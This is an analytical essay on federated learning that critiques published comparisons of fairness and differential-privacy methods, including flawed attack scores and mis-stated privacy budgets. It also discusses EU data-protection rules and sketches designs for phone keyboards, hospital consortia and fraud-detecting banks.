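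With server noise on evenly divided clothing data, the model was poor at every value of q. Its accuracy stayed between 32% and 36%, while loss disparity fell from 27.25 to 5.46. A variance of 27 means that clients' losses had a standard deviation of about 5, more than twice the loss of a model that guesses, even though all the clients held similar data. Training had probably gone wrong, and the apparent gain in fairness comes from comparing two broken models. On the uneven split, accuracy under the same noise went from 28% to 62% and then down to 35% as q rose, which also looks more like instability than an effect of q.

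### Three measures, three winners

The results for unevenly divided brain scans, with q = 1, show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Protection | Loss disparity | Attack score | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients add noise | 0.0545 | 0.71 | 0.0072 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 0.0456 | 0.94 | 0.0042 |
| Multi-party computation | 0.0524 | 0.77 | 0.0010 |

Homomorphic encryption gave the most even losses, but the membership attack succeeded most often against it. The attack succeeded least often against noise, but noise had the worst leakage rate and multi-party computation had the best. At q = 0, noise was both fairer and more resistant to the attack than either form of encryption, with a loss disparity of 0.0009 compared with 0.0020 and 0.0834.

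It makes sense that the attack does better against encrypted training, since encryption doesn't protect the finished model. The leakage rate is harder to interpret because it measures how far one record shifts a gradient but doesn't account for the noise that may hide the shift. A shift of 0.007 is easy to see in a gradient without noise, but noise of 0.1 would hide it.

Comparing the two encryption methods helps show how reliable these results are. Both compute the same sum as ordinary training, apart from rounding, so they should produce nearly the same model and nearly the same attack score. On these scans, their scores are 0.94 and 0.77, a wider gap than the one between multi-party computation and adding noise. At q = 0, their loss disparities differ by a factor of more than 40. Something other than the protection must be causing differences this large, perhaps chance or a difference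 in the code. The main results omit standard deviations, although the researchers calculated them, so readers can't tell how much is chance.

The figure of 0.94 is also doubtful because a separate test of homomorphic encryption on the unevenly divided scans gives attack scores of 0.76 and 0.77. But those scores, along with the loss disparities and leakage rates, are identical to the ones for the evenly divided scans, so someone may have copied them by mistake. In the tests of varying ε on the even split, q-FedSGD also has the same three loss disparities and three leakage rates for brain scans as for card transactions. The researchers trained a neural network on the scans and a logistic regression on the transactions, and two such different models are unlikely to agree to three significant figures.

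The direction of the attack results is more believable than their size. In all but one of the settings where the paper's results can be compared, the attack did worse against noise than against encryption. The exception is the unevenly split clothing dataset, where the homomorphic encryption scores again repeat those for the even split.

### What the attack score means

Wasif and colleagues define the score by a formula that compares the model's confidence in the right answer on N training records and N held-out records:

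score = (1/2N) · Σᵢ (confidence on training record i − confidence on held-out record i)

Each difference is at most 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. Most of the scores for encryption are higher than that.

Dropping the factor of one half would raise the maximum to 1. A score of 0.94 would then mean that the model was almost certain of the right answer on every training scan but gave the right answer almost no probability on new ones, making it useless for diagnosis. Adding 0.5 to the formula would make the score the success rate of an attacker who guesses "member" with a probability equal to the model's confidence, and random guessing would score 0.5. Scores of 0.15 and 0.21 would then mean that the model was more confident on records it had never seen, which is very unlikely. Elsewhere the paper gives a third definition, the fraction of correct guesses minus false positives. It is safest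 to use the scores only to compare methods within one test and not to interpret their absolute values.

That makes the paper's practical advice hard to follow. It suggests checking each client every few rounds and adjusting q to keep loss disparity below 0.02 and the attack score below 0.1. The lowest attack score in the main results is 0.15, so none of those configurations would pass. A bad model can easily meet the loss disparity limit. The checks also use clients' private data, so a system with a formal guarantee would have to add noise to them and count them towards its privacy budget.

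### Weak points in the design

The researchers reused settings tuned without privacy for every method. This probably makes the noise look more harmful than it has to be, as it did with Tory and colleagues' intrusion detector.

The stated ε is also unreliable, and in this case the error makes adding noise look more private than it is. In the published algorithm, the noise has a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ should be the largest effect that the protected data can have on an update. But the algorithm doesn't clip the updates, so there is no largest effect. Even if Δ were a true maximum, the noise would be too small because the formula leaves out δ. For δ = 10⁻⁵ and a single upload, the noise for a stated ε of 2 would give an actual ε of about 10, and the noise for a stated ε of 8 would give about 65. Clients take part in two rounds on average, and the algorithm doesn't add up the privacy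 losses.

Clients running q-FedAvg also send hₖ, which depends on their loss whenever q is above zero. The published algorithm adds noise to the update or encrypts it, but sends hₖ unprotected. The server needs only the sum of the clients' hₖ values, so secure aggregation could hide the individual values with little overhead.

Another problem is that the researchers made fraud less rare by using SMOTE, which creates artificial records by blending pairs of similar real ones. Raising the share of fraud from 0.17% to 5% takes about 14,500 artificial cases, made from fewer than 500 real ones, so each real case is used in about 60 artificial ones on average. A privacy guarantee for one row of the enlarged dataset therefore shows little about how well the person behind a real fraudulent transaction is protected.

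Accuracy means little on this dataset because a model that labels every transaction legitimate is right at least 95% of the time. The researchers found that all the fairness methods did about equally well on it, and that the uneven split changed accuracy by 0.000 under each of the nine privacy methods in their summary. We would see the same results if every model had learnt to label all transactions legitimate.

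### Which fairness method came first

The best fairness method depended on the data. Wasif and colleagues rated Ditto highest on clothing images, and on brain scans when the data was split evenly. When the split was uneven, they rated agnostic training highest on digits and brain scans. They found little difference on card fraud, though Ditto was slightly more consistent.

The effect of uneven data on accuracy varies in the same way. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the even to the uneven split as a proportion of accuracy on the even split, so a negative number means accuracy rose.

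| Method | Digits | Clothing | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-FedAvg | 0.327 | 0.005 | −0.042 |
| q-MAML | 0.211 | 0.002 | −0.169 |
| Agnostic | 0.044 | −0.021 | 0.158 |
| Ditto | −0.018 | 0.177 | 0.104 |

q-FedAvg lost a third of its accuracy on digits and almost none on clothing, while Ditto lost none on digits and a sixth on clothing. These figures measure how much accuracy changes between two splits, so a method that is equally poor on both would still score well. They also come from a comparison of fairness methods with no named privacy mechanism, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether Ditto or agnostic training would do better once it adds noise. There is reason to expect agnostic training to do worse, since it can put all the weight on one client and then needs far more noise.

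So the study doesn't establish that encryption is fairer than noise, or that a looser privacy budget is fairer than a strict one. Its finding that the ranking changes with the dataset is better supported. Errors in individual figures could produce some of the reversals but probably not all, and other researchers' tests show the same pattern.

### Other comparisons

*FedFDP* (2024) avoids one of the main faults by giving every method the same privacy budget, ε = 3.52 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and by clipping gradients before adding noise. On clothing pictures, the accuracy of private FedAvg rose from 61.7% at the strictest of four privacy budgets to 86.8% at the loosest. Over the same range, the paper's measure of unevenness between clients rose about 700-fold, from about a million to 800 million. This agrees with the digit results in the table above, and here the accuracy figures confirm that the fairest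 model was also the least accurate. Wasif and colleagues report loss disparities well below 1 for most of their models, so only the direction of the two results is comparable.

Researchers who test their own method tend to find that it wins. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2025) reports that its method beats the others in every test, though in one it performs about the same. The paper measures the variance of accuracy across clients during an attack by dishonest clients, and finds in a separate test that noise lowers accuracy on a spam dataset. Zhao and colleagues report that their method, DP-Ditto, was 99.98% fairer and 59% more accurate than FedAMP, another personalised method, after they added noise to both. If fairness means the variance of losses, a 99.98% improvement makes that variance 5,000 times smaller. Such a large gap suggests that FedAMP had stopped working under the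 noise. The comparison with pFedMe, the strongest rival, is more informative. DP-Ditto was 33% fairer and 10% more accurate.

*RESFL* (2025) gives each configuration an accuracy, a fairness score and a privacy score on FACET, a collection of photos of people. The researchers changed their method's settings one at a time and concluded that the defaults lie at or near the Pareto front. Such a search can show that nearby settings are no better, but it can't rule out a better combination of settings or a better method. A more useful result is that a constant learning rate made accuracy, fairness and privacy all worse than a rate that drops in steps. This suggests that a rival method may look dominated only because it was badly tuned.

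Even in tests without a privacy component, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) compares personalised methods over 11 combinations of data and settings. One of them, FedBABU, has a mean accuracy of 87.6%, against 83.4% for a version of FedAvg, but for the worst client FedBABU gets 55.3% and FedAvg 77.0%. Two methods at the top of the list differ by only 0.36 points on the worst client, and the paper treats them as equally good.

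None of the main general benchmarks listed in *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (2026) scores accuracy, fairness and a formal privacy guarantee together. pFL-Bench measures accuracy on new data, fairness across clients and system cost. PFLlib includes 37 algorithms and 24 datasets, and tests how much gradients leak. FLamby provides medical data collected at separate institutions, and other benchmarks test resistance to dishonest clients.

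### A test on thirteen real clients

*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller but more careful comparison. Its data come from a health study of 4,716 men who have sex with men in 13 European cities, 10.5% of whom had HIV. Each city is a client, so the differences between clients are real. The model uses survey answers to estimate who should have priority for testing. The researchers protected each participant's record and calculated ε separately for every city.

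The table gives the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best conventional model on pooled data | 0.696 |
| Each city alone | 0.565 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.607 |
| Federated with noise, worst city's ε between 22 and 224 | 0.629 to 0.650 |
| Federated with noise, ε = 8 | 0.553 |
| Federated with noise, ε = 4 | 0.524 |

The noisy models in the fourth row beat the ordinary federated one, but probably not because of the noise. Their training method also differed in other ways, and the cohort is small enough for chance to matter. The privacy guarantee is practically meaningless at those privacy budgets, as the researchers say. At ε = 8, the shared model did slightly worse than models that cities trained alone, and training alone would keep each city's data entirely private from the others.

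The separate accounting shows why the budgets were so large. The researchers had aimed for much smaller values of ε, but the noise needed to reach a given ε depends on how often training uses each record. With batches of 32, a city with 100 participants uses each record in about a third of its steps, and a city with 1,000 uses it in about 3%. The same noise therefore protects people in the small city much less. A single ε for the whole system has to be the largest of any city's, which here was the smallest city's. Many published comparisons state only the noise level or the target ε, so the real budgets of their small clients may be much larger.

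Rahman and colleagues also came across a hidden problem with combining methods. Their algorithm builds on FedProx, a variant of FedAvg with a penalty that keeps clients' models close to the shared one. With Opacus, a common software library for private training, the penalty stops working without warning unless the programmer applies it after the clipping and noise. A researcher who missed this would test private FedAvg but report the results as private FedProx.

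They measured fairness by checking each city's results after training and did nothing to even them out. The estimates were highly uncertain because each city had so few cases. An average city has about 360 participants and 38 people with HIV. If a fifth of them are in the test set, one missed case changes that city's detection rate by about 13 points, so a test could not reliably distinguish a fair method from an unfair one. Fairness is hardest to measure in the smallest cities, where the privacy guarantee was also weakest.

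## Choosing an algorithm for a particular setting

No published comparison ranks the methods reliably, so anyone who builds a federated system has to choose one based on the setting. The argument for choosing this way is that accuracy, fairness and privacy conflict, their relative importance differs between settings, and the ranking of methods changes with the data, so no single recommendation can suit everyone. There is a serious objection to each step of this argument.

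### A default that is nearly best everywhere

The conflicts are sometimes small. On the Adult data, the constrained private model of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues was as accurate as the ordinary one. If most settings are like this, one good default might perform nearly as well as the best method almost everywhere, and there would be no need to choose an algorithm for each setting.

Suppose a default algorithm is one percentage point less accurate than the best method in nine systems and 20 points less accurate in a tenth, an average gap of 2.9 points. Testing other methods on private data uses up privacy budget, which leaves less for training. If that lowers accuracy by more than 2.9 points, the default is better on average, although the tenth system still gets a poor model.

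But designers can make part of the choice without any tests on private data, because they know before training starts how many clients they have and who will receive the model. Client-level noise is a sensible default for ten million phones but a bad one for ten hospitals. A few defaults, one for each broad type of system, could avoid most of the large failures. The objection is therefore strong against long searches among similar methods but weak against choosing by type of system.

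### Common standards

The same loss of accuracy matters far more in a hospital than on a phone keyboard, because a missed tumour can kill a patient, while a bad word suggestion wastes a second of the phone owner's time. But designers who set their own priorities can do so after seeing the results, and call any outcome a good balance. Auditors could compare systems easily if every system had to use the same algorithm and meet the same limits.

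Uniform limits would ignore differences in scale, since a client-level ε of 1 is achievable for a keyboard with millions of users but not for ten hospitals. Uniform reporting is more practical. Every designer could state the protected unit, the total ε and δ, the ε of each client, the parties the guarantee covers, and the fairness measure with its margin of error. NIST's non-binding guidelines on differential privacy suit this audience. They present a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the protected unit at the top, resting on the algorithm, system security and data collection. Designers could also publish their priorities before testing, so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

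### One adjustable method

A single method with enough settings might cover most of the Pareto front. One candidate is private FedAvg with the exponent q from q-FFL, a cap on each client's weight, and Ditto's link between personal and shared models. Depending on the settings, this method becomes ordinary FedAvg, private FedAvg, or clients training alone. Careful tuning might also remove some of the reversals in published rankings.

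An adjustable method saves engineers from maintaining several programs, but the right choice still depends on the context. Someone has to find the right settings, and four settings with five values each give 625 combinations. Someone also has to make decisions that the settings don't cover, such as whether to protect the privacy of a patient or a whole hospital, and whether to even out accuracy between clients or between men and women.

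### Six questions to answer before training

Designers can answer most of these questions without touching private data.

| Question | One answer, and what it favours | Another answer, and what it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | The server: secure aggregation, with clients sharing out the noise | Only users of the model: a trusted server can add the noise |
| Who gets the finished model? | The public: noise, with a small total ε | Only the clients: less noise may do, if access rules limit attacks |
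| How many clients are there? | Millions: client-level privacy | About ten: privacy for each patient or customer |
| How do their data differ? | Different mixes, same right answers: one shared model | Different right answers: personal models |
| Whose equality matters? | Clients': capped reweighting, or personal models | Demographic groups': corrections based on group totals |
| May the system use sensitive attributes? | Yes: clients compute the totals and add noise | No: designers can check only client fairness |

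A single setting can have requirements that call for different methods. A hospital consortium may need personalized models because its hospitals use different scanners, and totals for each racial group because it must check for bias. The designers then have to combine methods and divide one privacy budget between them.

### Who counts as an outsider

In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises organisations to check whether an attacker could see gradients, watch the model change over time, isolate one client's update, or manipulate the model. If updates could expose identifiable people, the unit recommends combining federated learning with other privacy techniques.

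EU data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, so designers need to know whether an update or a model counts as anonymous. The EU and Spanish data protection authorities warn in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) against assuming that either does. Hogan Lovells notes in *AI and federated learning* that, under an earlier opinion of the EU's data protection board, whether updates are anonymous must be assessed case by case.

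Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), proposed in July 2026, the same dataset may be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), traces this approach to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A masked upload could then be personal data for the hospital that sent it and anonymous for a server that has no realistic way to unmask it, so the legal question would be close to the technical one about the adversary. The guidelines are still a draft, and the board invited comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

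EU data protection law may also loosen. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed a negotiating position on a separate "data omnibus", which is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes it as opening personal data to AI training and weakening data protection. If pooling data becomes legal in more cases, designers will also have to compare federated methods with a model trained on pooled data. Pooling avoids the errors caused by splitting data but requires people to trust whoever holds it.

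### Whose equality

The people a model harms are often not its clients. In a hospital consortium, the client is the hospital, but the patient suffers when the model is wrong. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness published up to December 2024 in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, and found that many did not specify whether they meant to protect institutions or people.

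Most of the papers tested their methods on standard datasets that researchers had split into artificial clients, and fewer than a tenth used data from the intended field of application. A method that evens out accuracy across rotated digits may do little for hospitals that differ in staff, equipment and patients all at once. Taik and colleagues also criticise schemes that give worse models to clients that contribute less. A clinic may contribute little because it is poor or because its patients are unusual, and those patients are then served by a worse model. They recommend identifying the possible harm and who would suffer it before choosing a fairness measure.

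Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, counted which kinds of fairness 38 healthcare studies considered. The categories overlap.

| Kind of fairness | Studies |
|---|---|
| Between patient groups, such as by race or sex | 22 |
| Between institutions | 19 |
| Several kinds at once | 11 |
| Combinations of characteristics, such as older women | 4 |

Checking accuracy separately by sex and by age can miss a gap between combined groups. Suppose a model is right for 90% of younger women and older men, but only 70% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people, so neither check finds a gap.

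Only five of the 38 studies included validation in real clinical use. The studies that made accuracy more even across institutions reported reducing its variance by 40 to 60%. Mir and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the papers they read in full (268 in one place, 302 in another), and the studies used different measures, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Sensitive attributes under the AI Act

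The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. The new Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. It lets them process "special categories" of data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The article itself does not require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

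According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 4a*, the special categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, although most experiments on group fairness use one of them. A bank comparing men and women therefore needs an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data, while one comparing ethnic groups must also meet the conditions of Article 4a.

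Several of those conditions affect the choice of algorithm:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the task.
- The organisation must not transmit the sensitive data to other parties or give them access.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- It must record why it needed them.

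The ban on transmission favours methods in which each client computes totals itself, as in the correction by Duan and colleagues, and adds noise before sending anything. Randomised response sends the server an altered copy of each person's attribute, which is harder to reconcile with the ban unless those copies count as anonymous. The duty to delete is a problem for methods that need to know a person's group at every decision, such as FDP-Fair. SaFer-FL reweights the training data, so it needs the attribute only during training. As far as published sources show, no court has applied the article to federated learning, so these are interpretations of the text, not settled law.

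The Act's main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 4a already applies, so organisations can test for bias before then.

### A phone keyboard

Suppose a company wants to train next-word prediction on ten million phones. Each client is a person, and the finished model goes to every phone, where anyone can study it. Client-level privacy therefore suits this setting, with noise added to the sum of many updates. Google chose this for its Gboard models. If the company also wants protection against its own server, it can use secure aggregation, with each phone adding part of the noise, or sealed server hardware like that in Google's newest system.

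The main fairness risk is that the model works poorly for people who write in a rare dialect. Agnostic training is a poor remedy because it can put all the weight on one phone, which requires far more noise. Collecting each owner's race or sex would create a new privacy risk, and the company can measure the problem in other ways, such as by language setting and region.

Training a separate model for the dialect is better if it has enough speakers. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million phones use it, and each round includes 6,500 phones. Separate training raises the number of dialect phones per round from about 65 to 6,500, but over 1,000 rounds each one takes part about 65 times instead of at most once. Keeping the same privacy guarantee then takes about √65, or eight, times as much noise. The dialect's signal is 100 times stronger, so the signal-to-noise ratio still improves about twelvefold.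 With only 1,000 speakers, a round could include at most 1,000 phones, and each would have to take part every time, so a shared model with some personalisation is probably better.

Personal dictionaries that stay on the phone can handle words that only one person uses, which no shared model can learn well under strong client-level privacy.

### A group of hospitals

If ten hospitals with 10,000 patients between them want to detect tumours on scans, they first need records that mean the same thing at every hospital. Li, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data*, describe common data models, which are shared formats that hospitals convert their records into. Some projects need only a shared format and no model training. In the US drug regulator's Sentinel system, the regulator sends a query to its partners, who run it on their own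 data and return the results, which the regulator combines. This is a simpler way to find out how often a drug causes a side effect than training a model, and it exposes less information.

A diagnostic model needs training on many patients. The EU and Spanish authorities cite a brain-tumour project that used federated learning because no single site had enough data. For the ten hospitals, the protected unit should be the patient, including all their scans, because protecting whole hospitals would require too much noise.

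A reasonable design starts from a model pre-trained on public images. At each step, every hospital includes each patient with the same probability, say 1%, and clips that patient's contribution. Secure aggregation sums about 100 contributions, and each hospital supplies part of the noise. The result is the same as if one trusted party had pooled the data, and every patient gets the same ε. This avoids the problem in the HIV study, where people in the smallest city had the weakest privacy protection. Each hospital can add a little extra noise in case others reveal theirs to the server.

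A hospital with 200 patients contributes only two per step on average, so the shared model may work poorly for it. Counting its patients twice would require twice as much noise. Instead, the hospital can adjust the shared model to its own scanners without adding noise, as long as the adjusted model and its predictions stay inside the hospital. Before joining, it should also check that the adjusted model does better than one trained only on its own patients, because the shared model in the HIV study did not always do so.

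The consortium should report accuracy for each hospital and for patient groups within hospitals, since accuracy can be even across hospitals but uneven across patient groups, or the reverse. Mir and colleagues found that a privacy budget (ε) between 1 and 5 typically kept accuracy adequate, but that researchers rarely asked patients about the budget. The ten hospitals are well placed to ask because they treat the patients themselves.

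### Banks detecting fraud

Taik and colleagues use fraud detection to show why one fairness measure may not be enough. Several banks train a shared model and want it to work for all of them. Their customers differ, so the model may treat demographic groups differently within each bank. The banks also compete, and may want rewards to match contributions, which could penalize a bank that serves a minority. Evening out accuracy across banks would help the model work for all of them, but would not solve the other two problems.

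The adversaries also differ from those in the other two cases. A bank may want to learn about a rival's business, and criminals may probe the model to find payments it lets through. The banks can keep the model private so that outsiders can't study its parameters, but each bank still holds a copy. Secure aggregation can't fully hide one bank's contribution from nine others that pool what they know, and noise strong enough to hide it would ruin the model. The banks therefore also need contracts that forbid such attacks.

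Banks should apply differential privacy to each customer rather than each transaction, because one customer may make hundreds of payments. Each bank can add up a customer's gradients and clip the total. The privacy loss for someone with accounts at two banks can then be up to twice the stated ε.

Demographic parity is a poor fairness measure here, because criminals may target some groups more often than others. Equal false-alarm rates are more useful, since a false alarm blocks an honest customer's payment. Gaps in false-alarm rates are also easier to measure than gaps in detection rates. With 100,000 honest payments per group and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, each group has only about 170 frauds, so if the model catches 80% of them, the gap in detection rates has a standard error of about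 4.3 points. The banks can therefore enforce a tight limit on the false-alarm gap, but can only watch for large gaps in detection rates.

For these reasons I would favour a shared model with customer-level noise, secure aggregation, and training weights based on group totals. Each bank can then set its own alarm threshold. Defences that discard unusual updates need care, because they can mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker, as Taik and colleagues note.

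The banks' legal obligations depend on how they use the scores. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose, and anti-money-laundering systems usually fall outside the list unless they are also used to assess creditworthiness. A bank that later uses fraud scores in loan decisions could therefore face the stricter rules and need bias checks that were previously optional.

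### What choosing costs

Under the basic composition rule, testing 20 different settings on private data at ε = 1 each gives a total ε of 20, even if the designers publish only the best model. With Gaussian noise and careful accounting, the total grows more slowly, but keeping the original guarantee still takes about √20, or 4.5, times as much noise in each trial.

Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that a random stopping rule can be much cheaper. After each trial, the designers stop with a fixed probability γ and otherwise train another model with randomly chosen settings. At the end they release only the model with the best score. With γ = 0.05 they run 20 trials on average. If no two models have the same score, the chance of releasing a particular model h is

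γ · p(h) / (γ + (1 − γ) · b(h))²

where p(h) is the chance that one trial produces h, and b(h) is the chance that one trial produces a better model. When one person's data change, p(h) and b(h) each change by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator can therefore change by e^ε and the squared denominator by e^(2ε), which gives a total budget of 3ε however many trials the designers expect to run. This calculation assumes that δ is zero and that ε covers the score as well as the model. Later work extends the approach to Gaussian noise.

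This reduction in privacy loss is hard to obtain in federated learning, because the proof assumes that everyone sees only the winning model. An ordinary server and the participating clients see every round of every trial, so the privacy losses with respect to them still add up. The method fits best when all the trials run inside sealed hardware. It also needs a single score, so someone must decide in advance how many points of accuracy a smaller fairness gap is worth.

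Large systems have a simpler option, which is to run each trial on different devices. A company with ten million phones can set aside 500,000, split them into 20 groups, and run one trial on each at ε = 1. A separate group can score the results, and the remaining phones train the final model. Each phone's data enter the process once, so the budget stays at 1. Ten hospitals with 10,000 patients would have only a few hundred per trial, too few for a reliable comparison. They would do better to tune on public scans, as PAC-DP does for clipping limits, and test a few settings on their own data. If the public scans differ much from theirs, the settings may not work as well.

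Comparing fairness is harder still, because the server needs to know how each client fares and encryption hides exactly that. Sums can recover some of it. If K clients have accuracies aₖ, the variance is

V = (1/K) Σₖ aₖ² − ((1/K) Σₖ aₖ)²

so the server needs only the totals of aₖ and aₖ², which secure aggregation can provide. The worst client's accuracy isn't a sum, but clients can report which of ten accuracy bands they fall into, and the server can add up the counts.

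With 10,000 phones and client-level ε = 1, noise changes the count in each accuracy band by about 1.4 phones. The estimated number of phones with accuracy below 50% is off by about three, which hardly matters if the true number is 300. With ten hospitals, the same error makes the count useless. Hospitals can instead protect individual patients. If a hospital tests the model on 500 patients and adds the same noise to its number of correct predictions, its reported accuracy is off by about 0.3 percentage points. The other hospitals then learn how well the model works there, and competing institutions such as banks may refuse to share that information.

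Designers who compare many settings on few people can also overestimate how fair the best one is. Suppose 20 settings are equally good for the worst-off hospital, and each measurement has an independent standard error of three points. On average, the best of the 20 results will look about 5.6 points better than it really is. The designers need fresh patients to check the setting they choose, and in a small consortium that leaves fewer patients for training.
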